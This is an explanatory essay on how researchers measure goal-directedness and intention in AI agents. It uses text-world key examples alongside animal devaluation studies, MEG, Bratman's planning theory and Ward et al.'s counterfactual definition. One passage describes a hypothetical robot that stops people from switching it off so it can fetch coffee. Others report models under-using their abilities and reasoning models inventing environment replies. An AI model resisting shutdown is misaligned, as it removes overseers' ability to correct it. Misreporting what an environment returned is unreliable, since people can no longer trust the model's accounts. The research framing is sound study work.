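An animal performs a *goal-directed* action because of the outcome it expects, whereas a familiar situation triggers a *habit* even if the animal no longer values the outcome. A rat that presses a lever for food could be doing either. In an *outcome devaluation* test, psychologists make the food worthless to the rat and see whether it still presses.

*Investigating habits* describes an early version of this test by Adams. Animals learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with a drug that causes nausea, so the animals came to dislike the food. Animals with moderate training pressed less when they returned to the lever. Pressing it had never made them ill, so they must have combined the knowledge that the lever produced this food with the knowledge that the food was now bad. Animals trained for much longer kept pressing. *Speed/Accuracy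 Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that many later studies repeated this result.

The lever delivers no food during the test, because a rat that pressed out of habit could then taste the spoiled food and learn to stop.

A rat might also press less because it is ill or full. To allow for this, the experiment in *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* used two levers, one for food pellets and one for sugar solution. The rats had free access to one of the rewards for an hour before the test. If $V$ is the number of presses for the reward that kept its value and $D$ the number for the other, the devaluation index is

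$$\frac{V - D}{V + D}.$$

A rat that presses 40 times for one and 10 times for the other scores 0.6. A rat that presses equally often for both scores 0, which suggests a habit.

A devaluation test can mistake pursuit of a goal for a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) point out in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the reward hasn't really lost its value, continuing to work for it is goal-directed. Long practice doesn't prove that behavior is a habit either. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining them, and failed each time.

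### Making the study worthless

To run this test with the key, an experimenter could add a cellar behind a second locked door. The kitchen table has a brass key for the study and a silver key for the cellar, and the agent can carry only one. It earns a point for entering either room. After many games, the experimenter tells it that entering the study no longer earns a point. Each test game ends as soon as the agent picks up a key, so it gets no feedback. If it takes the silver key in 18 games out of 20, its index is (18 − 2) ÷ 20 = 0.8. To control for a general preference for silver keys, the experimenter would tell half of the agents that the cellar, rather than the study, no longer earns them a point.

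A language model's weights don't change during a run, so any habit must come from its training or from copying earlier actions in its context. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a version of the test that does change the weights. One copy of an agent gets a short period of further training with rewards, and an identical copy gets a long one. The experimenter then either tells the agent that the reward is worthless or, in a separate phase, sets the reward to zero without telling the agent.

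Schulz and Scheuber warn that behaviour in such simple tasks reveals little, because an agent can solve them in many ways. A language model's training text also includes descriptions of habits, so the model might imitate a well-practised agent. To check for this, they suggest giving an untrained copy the whole training history as text. If that copy behaves the same way, the training may have added nothing beyond what a description can provide.

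Menon and colleagues ran something close to a devaluation test when they switched the goal in their trading agents' system prompt from profit to emissions. Some of the agents kept pursuing profit. Habit could explain this, but so could overlooking the edit. Asking the agents to state their current goal would help distinguish the two.

In the grid with a useless key, removing the door breaks the link between the key and the goal but leaves the goal as valuable as before. The animal counterpart is *contingency degradation*, in which the experimenter gives the reward whether or not the animal acts. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains that animals then act less, which shows that they keep track of what their actions achieve.

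An agent could also fail either test through lack of skill. If it can't remember which key opens which door, it will take the wrong one even if it cares little about the study.

### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They compare what the agent achieved with what it could have achieved:

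$$GD = \frac{\bar R_{\text{agent}} - \bar R_{\text{random}}}{\bar R_{\text{full}} - \bar R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $\bar R_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's average return, or total reward. $\bar R_{\text{random}}$ is the average return from choosing actions at random, and $\bar R_{\text{full}}$ is the best average return that any policy could reach with the same relevant abilities. An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the agent's abilities.

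Suppose an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 10, 8 and 6 cm high. It can measure the blocks, but the readings are noisy. These figures are invented:

| | 18 cm tower | 16 cm tower | 14 cm tower | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.0 cm |
| Full use of ability | 80% | 20% | 0% | 17.6 cm |
| What the agent built | 50% | 40% | 10% | 16.8 cm |

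The agent's goal-directedness is (16.8 − 16.0) ÷ (17.6 − 16.0) = 0.5. Another agent that built the same towers would score 1 if it were so bad at measuring that 16.8 cm was the best average it could manage.

The hard part is estimating how well a model would do if it fully used its ability. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. A program then took the blocks from the tower task, added similar errors to their true heights, and stacked the two that seemed tallest. Repeating this 10,000 times gave the average tower height the model should reach if it measured as carefully as it had before.

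They used four tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

| Task | What the agent must do | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower from two blocks | It has to measure the blocks, with a typical error of 10% |
| Cognitive effort | Divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height | It knows the heights but has to compare many arrangements |
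| Plan and execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it | One action in five may be replaced by a random one, and passages from Wikipedia interrupt the run |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | It has to measure, plan and build |

### What the block experiments found

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, and three Gemini models. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls small enough that they could have been due to chance.

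The clearest problem was careless measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when estimating height was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

Measuring less can be sensible, since an agent looking for the two tallest blocks can ignore one that is clearly short. In a successful run, the same model measured the two leading blocks four times each and the other two once each. But most models also built worse towers than their measuring ability predicted, so sensible effort-saving alone doesn't explain why they measured less.

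The models might have done worse only because the larger task had a longer context. To check, the researchers took the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so context length did not fully explain the worse results.

Goal-directedness also differed from overall performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement that the researchers specified, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

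The researchers also tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's effort directly on the information-gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed far below the level its abilities predicted. The discouraging prompt is a crude form of devaluation. The drop in performance shows that the model's effort depended partly on whether the prompt presented the result as important.

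In another test, the agent had to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower fell when it reached a certain height. The agent could then give up or start again. Models with higher goal-directedness scores generally rebuilt more, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern.

Persistence is not always a sign that an agent is pursuing a goal, however. Everitt and colleagues note that a language model can get stuck repeating an output, and some of the weaker models did so when measuring blocks. If a test only counted measurements, such a loop would look like dedication. The main score can't fully separate pursuit of a goal from habit either. Because block heights are random, an agent can't rely on a memorised list of commands, but it could still get full marks with a fixed routine of measuring every block five times and stacking the two tallest.

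The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one, and that it knows how to combine the steps. The transcripts mostly support the second assumption, although the researchers had to hint that a first arrangement might not be the best. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that developers had trained to finish quickly might measure too little because it was pursuing that aim instead.

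We can learn little about current models from these scores. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic scoring difficult. Cui and colleagues found the same fault in *TALES*, where a dedicated tool for submitting commands greatly reduced the harm. Such a tool might also help in Everitt and colleagues' tests. Arghal and colleagues tested a newer model and controlled for ability differently, by changing grids without making them harder and by judging moves against a decoded map.

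### Predicting actions from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system when this helps us predict what it does. The paper's measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

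This requires a prediction of how an agent with that goal would act, even if it often made mistakes. For a single choice, the prediction is

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s])}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a', s])},$$

where the utility $U$ is a number for how good the outcome is. When $\beta$ is 0, the predicted agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The name "maximum entropy" refers to the fact that, for any level of success, this is the most random behaviour that achieves it, so the prediction assumes nothing else about the agent.

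Over a series of choices, $\pi_\beta$ also takes later steps into account. For an agent that sees the full state, the score is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \tfrac{1}{|A|}\right)\right],$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. The score is highest when the goal predicts every action with certainty.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right to find cheese. The same sums work for the key. Suppose a note in the hall says whether the key is in the kitchen, to the east, or in the cellar, to the west, and each is equally likely. Getting the key is worth 1 and missing it −1. If the agent goes to the right room 80% of the time, the best value of $\beta$ is ln 2, which also predicts the right room 80% of the time. The score is

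$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19.$$

An agent that always went to the right room would score ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

The two measures can disagree sharply. In this table, every agent except the third can read the note perfectly:

| Agent | Gets the key | Everitt's score | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the note | 100% | 1 | 0.69 |
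| Follows the note 80% of the time | 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Misreads the note 20% of the time but always follows what it reads | 80% | 1 | 0.19 |
| Always goes east | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes to the wrong room | 0% | −1 | 0.69 |

MEG doesn't correct for ability, so the careless agent and the one that misreads get the same score. An agent that reliably avoids the key also gets the maximum score, though MacDermott and colleagues say a minus sign could mark such cases. However, MEG needs no separate test of ability. It can also help when the goal is unknown, because researchers can search many possible utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour.

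The agent that always goes east scores 0 only because the key moves. If the key were always in the kitchen, this fixed habit would get full marks on both measures. Moving the key wouldn't detect an agent that had learned "kitchen" as a cue to go east and "cellar" as a cue to go west. Detecting that habit would take a devaluation test, in which the note stays the same but the key becomes worthless.

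A high MEG score also doesn't show whether an agent wants something for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate step, the agent will seem at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. For example, if the agent only decides whether to fetch the key, and the rest happens automatically, it will seem at least as directed towards holding the key as towards entering the study.

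Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of goal pursuit than reaching a hard one. In a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four and computed the best policy for each size. MEG for the stated goal fell as the target grew, although every policy was optimal, because more ways of moving would have reached the target. The score measures how much evidence the behaviour provides for a goal, so a low score doesn't show that the agent has no goal.

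Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness by comparing how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, such as optimising a randomly chosen reward and choosing actions at random. In this example, a policy is more goal-directed if the first is more likely to produce it. They use a classifier to estimate the ratio of the two likelihoods. For language models, they trained copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, using either one random token of each text or all of them as the training signal. A classifier could tell from a copy's activations which way it had been trained, even on a different set of problems. This is weak evidence about goals, because it shows that the training signal affects activations, and a model trained on fewer tokens need not be any more goal-directed.

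### What watching an agent cannot reveal

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, because the observer may not know what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how limited such predictions are for an agent that chooses the best action according to its own model of the world.

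Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how well each works for its current patients, and an observer has seen all the results. The patients then start taking another drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that only 40% of them had before. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that fit all the earlier results equally well but disagree about the new situation:

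| Chance of a good outcome with the new drug | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 80% | 40% |

The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose. The models make different predictions for the 60% of patients whose blood pressure has changed, because the old results don't show how those patients would respond.

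In this case, the smallest advantage that the AI could expect from treatment $d$ over treatment $d'$ is

$$\Delta_{\min} = P_d(z, \text{good}) + P_{d'}(z, \text{bad}) - 1,$$

where $P_d(z, \text{good})$ is the share of all patients on treatment $d$ who already had the new blood pressure $z$ and did well. The formula assumes the worst about everyone else, that they would do badly on $d$ and well on $d'$. The observer can rule out $d'$ only if the result is positive. Here it is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 the other way round, so neither choice can be ruled out. If every patient had already had that blood pressure, the formula would give the ordinary difference between the two success rates, and the uncertainty would disappear.

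The same difficulty arises with the key. An agent that fetches it whenever the door is locked may believe that the key is needed to open the door, or that nobody can enter the study without carrying it. Both beliefs lead to the same commands unless the door is open, when only the second would make the agent fetch the key.

Seeing the agent in more environments narrows the range of actions it might take. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows that something has changed, but not how, cannot rule out any action. If the agent is pursuing a substitute for the observed goal, the observer cannot predict anything from its past behaviour without assuming something about how closely the two goals are related.

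In a text world, the experimenter can avoid part of this problem by leaving the door open, running the agent again and observing what it does instead of predicting it. The theorems still apply to every situation the experimenter hasn't tried, and a real house or office has far more of those than a three-room game.

### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, either from behaviour or from a network's internals. Some of its objections are easier than others to address in a controlled text world.

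Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) can't distinguish searching from wandering when a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that contains none, because no route is better than any other. The same problem arises when an agent opens every cupboard to look for a key that isn't there. The experimenter can deal with this by including the game in a larger set where most games contain the key and the agent can't tell in advance which game it is in. Searching then improves the agent's chances across the set.

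With two mice, each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. The simple causal model behind MEG then no longer works, and methods from game theory quickly require too much computation. An experimenter can avoid this problem by putting only one agent in the world, but not when studying a town like Smallville, where the characters influence one another.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against internal measures because different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and found that classifiers given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying the task. These are reasonable grounds not to expect one probe to work on every model. They are much weaker evidence against the probes used on language-model agents, which read activations inside a single network. Sorting points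 into two groups is also a poor example of having a goal, and running one of the small networks on a few points would probably have shown which task it had learned.

They also argue that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the agent. A mouse might be searching for cheese even though it represents only something yellow. An experimenter can separate cheese from other yellow things by adding a yellow sponge. In our text world, the equivalent is a brass spoon that the game describes in much the same words as the key. If the agent takes the spoon, it was following the description and not looking for something that opens the door.

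One hard objection is that the same behavior can fit several goals, some more specific than others. An agent that fetches the key to a study might be trying to get that key, any key that fits, or a way into the room. It might also be trying to do whatever the user asks, or to continue the game as such games usually go. The experimenter can separate some of these goals by adding a second key that fits, opening a window into the study, or having the user cancel the request. But each change tests only the alternatives someone has thought of, and two descriptions of the goal that predict the same actions in every game so far may predict different ones in the next.

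Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the researchers' framework for modelling it, and they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic multi-agent simulations. Scores do depend on the framework, but they aren't arbitrary. Once researchers have specified the goal, the available actions and the standard of comparison, the agent's behaviour determines the result, and other researchers can check it. The same agent can score well for "get into the study" and badly for "get the brass key", and both scores can be correct.

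## What would make getting the key an intention?

An agent can fetch the key in pursuit of a goal without intending to fetch it, because "intention" is usually a narrower idea than "goal". Suppose the agent has found the study door locked and read that there is a key in the kitchen. It might want the key, predict that it will have the key, intend to get it, or take it intentionally.

An agent that wants the key may also want to save steps by staying in the hall, and these wants don't settle which it will do. An agent can also predict something without wanting it, as when it expects to wake a cat on its way through the kitchen. If it intends to get the key, it has settled on getting it, and this should shape what it does and plans from then on. In Smallville, four of the characters who missed the Valentine's party said they were interested but had made no plan to go that day. If they had any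 attitudes at all, they wanted to go but didn't intend to.

An agent may take a key intentionally without having had a prior intention to take that particular key. The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a similar case in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise. A player with a gun in each hand wins a video game by hitting either of two targets, but the game shuts down if both are about to be hit at once. The player shoots at both to improve the odds. Bratman argues that the player doesn't intend to hit both, and has no reason to intend to hit one rather than the other. Yet a player who hits the left target still hits it intentionally.

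### Bratman's planning theory

In Bratman's (1987) theory, intentions are parts of larger plans. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives two reasons for deciding in advance. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to settle some questions before the moment of action. People also need to coordinate their actions with those of others and with their own later activities.

Bratman's example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it leaves open how he will get to the airport, which he must decide in time. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he has also planned to meet a friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without comparing prices. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. If he decides to take a cab at six, then at six he will normally at least try to take one.

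The plan has layers, since the cab is a means of getting to the airport, and getting to the airport is a means of catching the flight. For the agent in the hall, going east is a step toward getting the key, which is a step toward getting into the study.

Intentions also resist reconsideration. Bratman would have to reconsider the flight on learning that it was impossible, but not on finding yet another reason to take it. Most of the interesting cases lie between these. Suppose the agent has settled on the kitchen key and then sees a notice about a spare. Using the spare would save one action, but reading the notice would take two. If the agent stopped to read, it would be right to change its plan, yet it would end up worse off than if it had ignored the notice. Reconsidering pays only if

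$$B > C,$$

where $B$ is the benefit of the better plan and $C$ is the cost of finding it. An agent can't work this out every time without paying much of the cost, so Bratman thinks people rely on habits of reconsideration, which are reasonable if they work well in the long run. If it is obvious that changing the plan would be worth it, a reasonable person changes it.

Bratman contrasts this with a remark by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given one's present beliefs. On that view, an intention is only as stable as the reasons behind it.

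### Looking for these features in a text world

Each part of Bratman's theory suggests a change to the game:

| Feature of an intention | Change to the game | What an agent that intends to get the key should do |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the question of means | The agent doesn't know where the key is | Search for it |
| Rules out conflicting options | The agent can carry only one object and finds a lamp | Leave the lamp for now |
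| Controls action when the time comes | The agent reaches the table where the key is | Take it without a reminder |
| Leaves the details open | The key moves to another room | Change its route but still go for the key |
| Resists reconsideration | The agent hears of another key that may be slightly nearer | Usually keep to its choice |
| Ends when success is impossible | Someone melts the key | Stop trying to get it |

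An agent could pass most of these tests by working out the best action afresh at every step. Resistance to reconsideration is more distinctive of an intention. To test for this, the experimenter could put identical keys in the kitchen and the cellar, equally far away, and let the agent choose one. Before the agent moves, something irrelevant to the choice happens, such as a clock striking. An agent with an intention would keep to its choice, while one that was indifferent and chose afresh would switch keys about half the time.

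However, language models tend to copy earlier text, so an agent might repeat "I'll go to the kitchen" only because it has already written it. An experimenter could check by announcing that the kitchen key has snapped. An agent that was only copying might still go to the kitchen, but one that intended to use the key should give up that intention.

By this standard, the two models that ARC Prize compared in spring 2026 fell short in opposite ways. GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had nearly settled, and Claude Opus 4.7 kept theories it had good reason to drop.

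### Software with built-in intentions

Bratman's theory became the philosophical foundation of belief-desire-intention software, according to Agent Communications Vault's *Two Faces of Intention*. A typical program keeps separate records of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has adopted. It repeatedly updates its beliefs, chooses among its goals and carries out the next step of its plans. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) quotes a well-known definition of intention from this line of work, Cohen and Levesque's (1990) "choice with commitment".

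In such a program, "get the key" is an intention in the designer's sense because the code treats entries in the third record as commitments. A language model has no such record unless its scaffold supplies one, and even then the model may not act on the entries.

The designer also decides how readily the program reconsiders its plans. Bratman suggests choosing the general rule that works best overall, even if the program then sometimes keeps to a plan when changing it would obviously be better. A puzzle by Gregory Kavka shows how this could help. A billionaire will give you a million dollars if, at midnight, you really intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a while. The money arrives before you have to drink, so by then you have no reason to drink it. If you can foresee that, you may be unable to form the intention. A machine that always carried out such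 plans could form it and win the money. Bratman thinks this might be a sensible design for a machine but would not tell a reflective person to drink.

### An objection from reinforcement learning

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, challenges Bratman's account of the order in which people plan. In his account, an agent first forms an intention, which settles what to aim for, and then works out how to achieve it. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* instead defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. This definition comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from the results of their choices.

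In a simulation, the value of an end depends on the means. Suppose reaching the study is worth 10 points and reaching the cellar 8, but the agent finds the study key only half the time and always finds the cellar key. Trying for the study is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points on average, so the agent should choose the cellar. To make that choice, it has to consider how it would get into each room, so it selects the means and the end together.

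This is a good objection to a strict sequence of choosing ends first and means second. It is a weaker objection to the idea that agents need intentions, because simulation takes time too. An agent that chooses the cellar in this way and doesn't repeat the whole simulation at every step relies on something very like an intention. The abstract cites experiments in which people's first choices reflect what is likely to happen later. These results show that people look ahead when they choose, but they don't show whether people stick to their choices.

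*Disjunctivism about Intending* makes a more radical criticism. It argues that acting with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or trying and failing to do it intentionally, and that the two cases share no mental state. If that is right, there is no single inner state behind both successful and failed attempts to get the key for researchers to find.

### Would the agent still fetch the key?

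Another approach defines intention by the reasons for an action. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) point out that belief-desire-intention frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion and don't combine easily with statistical learning. They wanted a definition that would also apply to trained networks. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed under it.

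Let $a$ be the chosen action, $a'$ an alternative that would otherwise be worse, $o$ the outcome and $U$ the agent's utility. In the simplest case, the agent intends $o$ if there is an $a'$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a',\ o \text{ guaranteed}].$$

Suppose the agent in the hall gets 10 points for ending up in the study and loses one for each action. Fetching the key and entering the study takes five actions, so the agent scores 5. Entering the kitchen also wakes the cat, which doesn't affect the score.

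| Guaranteed outcome | Alternative | Score without the guarantee | Score with it | Does the agent intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has the key | unlock door, go north | −2 | 8 | Yes |
| The door is open | go north | −1 | 9 | Yes |
| The agent is in the study | do nothing | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| The cat is awake | do nothing | 0 | 0 | No |

If the door were already open, the agent would score 9 points by walking straight in and only 6 by fetching the key first. That shows it fetches the key to open the door. To test whether it intends to get the key, the experimenter should leave the door locked and give the agent the key. If the agent then skips the kitchen, it had been going there to get the key.

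These two tests can give different results. If an agent still went to the kitchen when the door was open, but not when it already had the key, it would seem to want the key for something other than opening the door.

The full definition covers actions with several reasons. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to impress friends and to pay less tax, and would keep the money if she could get only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing one benefit would not make keeping the money just as good, but guaranteeing all three would. The definition therefore uses a set of outcomes $Y$ and compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat\pi$:

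$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{\,Y_{\pi \mid W}}\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the expected utility of the alternative when the outcomes in $Y$ are fixed, in a chosen set of circumstances $W$, as $\pi$ would have made them. Both $Y$ and $W$ must be as small as possible. This excludes the charity newsletter that Alice also receives, because guaranteeing it adds nothing. It also excludes luck, so if someone else sometimes opens the study door before the agent gets there, the agent doesn't intentionally cause the door to open on those occasions.

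The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs about the world. An agent that picks up a "brass ornament" without realising that it is the study key has taken the key but did not intend to take a key.

### Means and side effects

Waking the cat is a *side effect*, while getting the key is a *means*. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. The law sometimes treats an almost certain side effect as indirectly intended, but this definition deliberately excludes that sense.

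Bratman's theory gives the same result for the cat. An agent that only expects to wake the cat won't look for ways to wake it, won't reject a quieter route, and won't try again if the cat stays asleep. *Contrastive Intentions* adds that intending something involves being in favour of it, whereas an agent need not favour a side effect. It also cites experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which people readily said that someone brought about a foreseen effect intentionally, but most avoided saying that the person intended it.

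Some intended means matter more than others. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that must fetch coffee and can do so only if nobody switches it off first. Under their definition, if the robot stops people from switching it off so that it can get the coffee, it intends to stop them, just as it intends to get the beans.

### Tests on trained systems

Nobody can read a language model's utility function, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. If $\Gamma(M)$ is the policy that an agent adopts in a world $M$, the agent intends the outcomes in a minimal set $Y$ if fixing them changes its policy:

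$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_{Y_{\pi \mid W}}).$$

The two versions provably agree if the agent chooses the best policy in every altered world and changes policy only when it gains by doing so. Without those assumptions, the behavioural version applies very widely. Under it, a thermostat would count as intending to warm a room, because it switches off the heating if the room is already warm.

Ward and colleagues first applied their definition of intention to earlier experiments with agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so the agent did not intend to get the coin. Agents that had trained with coins in many places went to the coin wherever it was.

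They then tried the test on GPT-4, which they prompted to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already contained the word "banana", it agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

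In another version, which resembled the key and the door, the prompt added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first. Once the user had said it, GPT-4 moved on to getting them to say "banana".

In a medical example, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided the user had no allergy to it. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help.

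The last example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or the name may have led it to prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful.

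These are demonstrations with one example exchange for each prompt. In all of them, the only way to guarantee an outcome was to change the prompt, but a model may respond to new words for many reasons. The apple is a useful control because it shows that not every fruit stopped the hints. In a text world, an experimenter can often run a better test by changing the state of the game and leaving the instructions alone.

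### Did the agent intend to get the useless key?

In the grids built by Arghal and colleagues, the agent sometimes fetched a key when there was no door to open. Their conjecture about associations from training could mean either that the letter K triggers a habit or that the agent has a separate attraction to having keys. Alternatively, the agent may have made a navigation error or mistakenly believed it needed the key.

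Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent would intend to get the key only if it had the mistaken belief or the attraction. With the mistaken belief, it intends to get the key as a means to the goal, even though the key is useless. With the attraction, getting the key is part of what it aims for.

Four changes would help to tell these explanations apart. The table shows what should happen to the agent's trips to the key's square:

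| Explanation | Replace the key with open floor | Start the agent with a key, but leave one on the grid | State that the goal needs no key | Make taking the key cost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation error | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Mistaken belief | Stop | Stop | Stop | Continue while the goal is worth the cost |
| Habit | Stop | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Attraction | Stop | Stop, if one key is enough | Continue | Stop once the cost is too high |

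Because the agent's moves are partly random, researchers would have to compare rates over many runs. Detours may also have more than one cause. An agent that mostly ignores keys might make a few by mistake and a few out of habit.

The grid with two equally short paths is a purer test of attraction to the key. If the agent cares only about reaching the goal, the two paths are equally good even when it isn't guaranteed a key, so getting the key can't be its reason for choosing the path that has one. If the agent also values having the key, the path without it is worse, but guaranteeing the agent a key makes the paths equal again. Researchers could therefore give the agent a key at the start and see whether its preference between the paths disappears.

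Bratman's theory sets a higher standard for intention, since an attraction to keys is closer to a desire. The agent would have to settle on getting the key and then, for instance, find a way round if a wall appeared in its path. The prompt that Arghal and colleagues print contains a description of the current grid and an instruction to choose the next move from the information provided. If the prompt includes no earlier reasoning, a commitment can't carry over from one move to the next. The agent could have a reason for each move because it arrives at the same aim again at every step, without ever keeping to a decision.

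### Williams on intention-like representations

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has examined whether anything researchers have found inside language models counts as an intention. The abstract of the paper, "Intention-like representations in language models?", is on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, and Williams explains the argument in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*. Williams uses five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, but doesn't present them as an agreed definition. The last two draw heavily on Bratman.

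| Property | What it means for the key | Williams's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state helps to bring it about that the agent has the key, instead of recording that it does | Some evidence, with complications |
| Distality | The state can concern a key the agent will fetch much later | Fairly strong |
| Abstraction | The state can be as general as "find a way in" | Fairly strong |
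| Commitment | The state settles on one option and stays in place | Weakest |
| Planning | The state prompts steps towards the key and constrains other plans | Fairly strong in one of the two cases |

One of Williams's two candidates is the *function vector*, described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). When a model sees examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, a few attention heads carry a compact representation of that task. If researchers add this vector while the model processes the word "common" on its own, the model can produce "rare". The vector directs what the model does, and it represents a general task rather than one particular answer.

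The other candidate is the set of features for planned rhymes that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of these, a "rabbit" feature, shaped the second line of the couplet about the carrot. These features are Williams's best evidence of planning, and Maar and colleagues also report implicit planning in much smaller models.

The main complication about directive function is that, in a stronger sense of "function", a state's function depends on how it arose. A heart is supposed to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier organisms survive. A language model is first trained only to predict the next token of existing text, so a state that later steers its writing may be a by-product of prediction. Later training often involves producing text, which could give the state a directive function in this stronger sense. The same state may also play a different role while the model is still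 reading the prompt.

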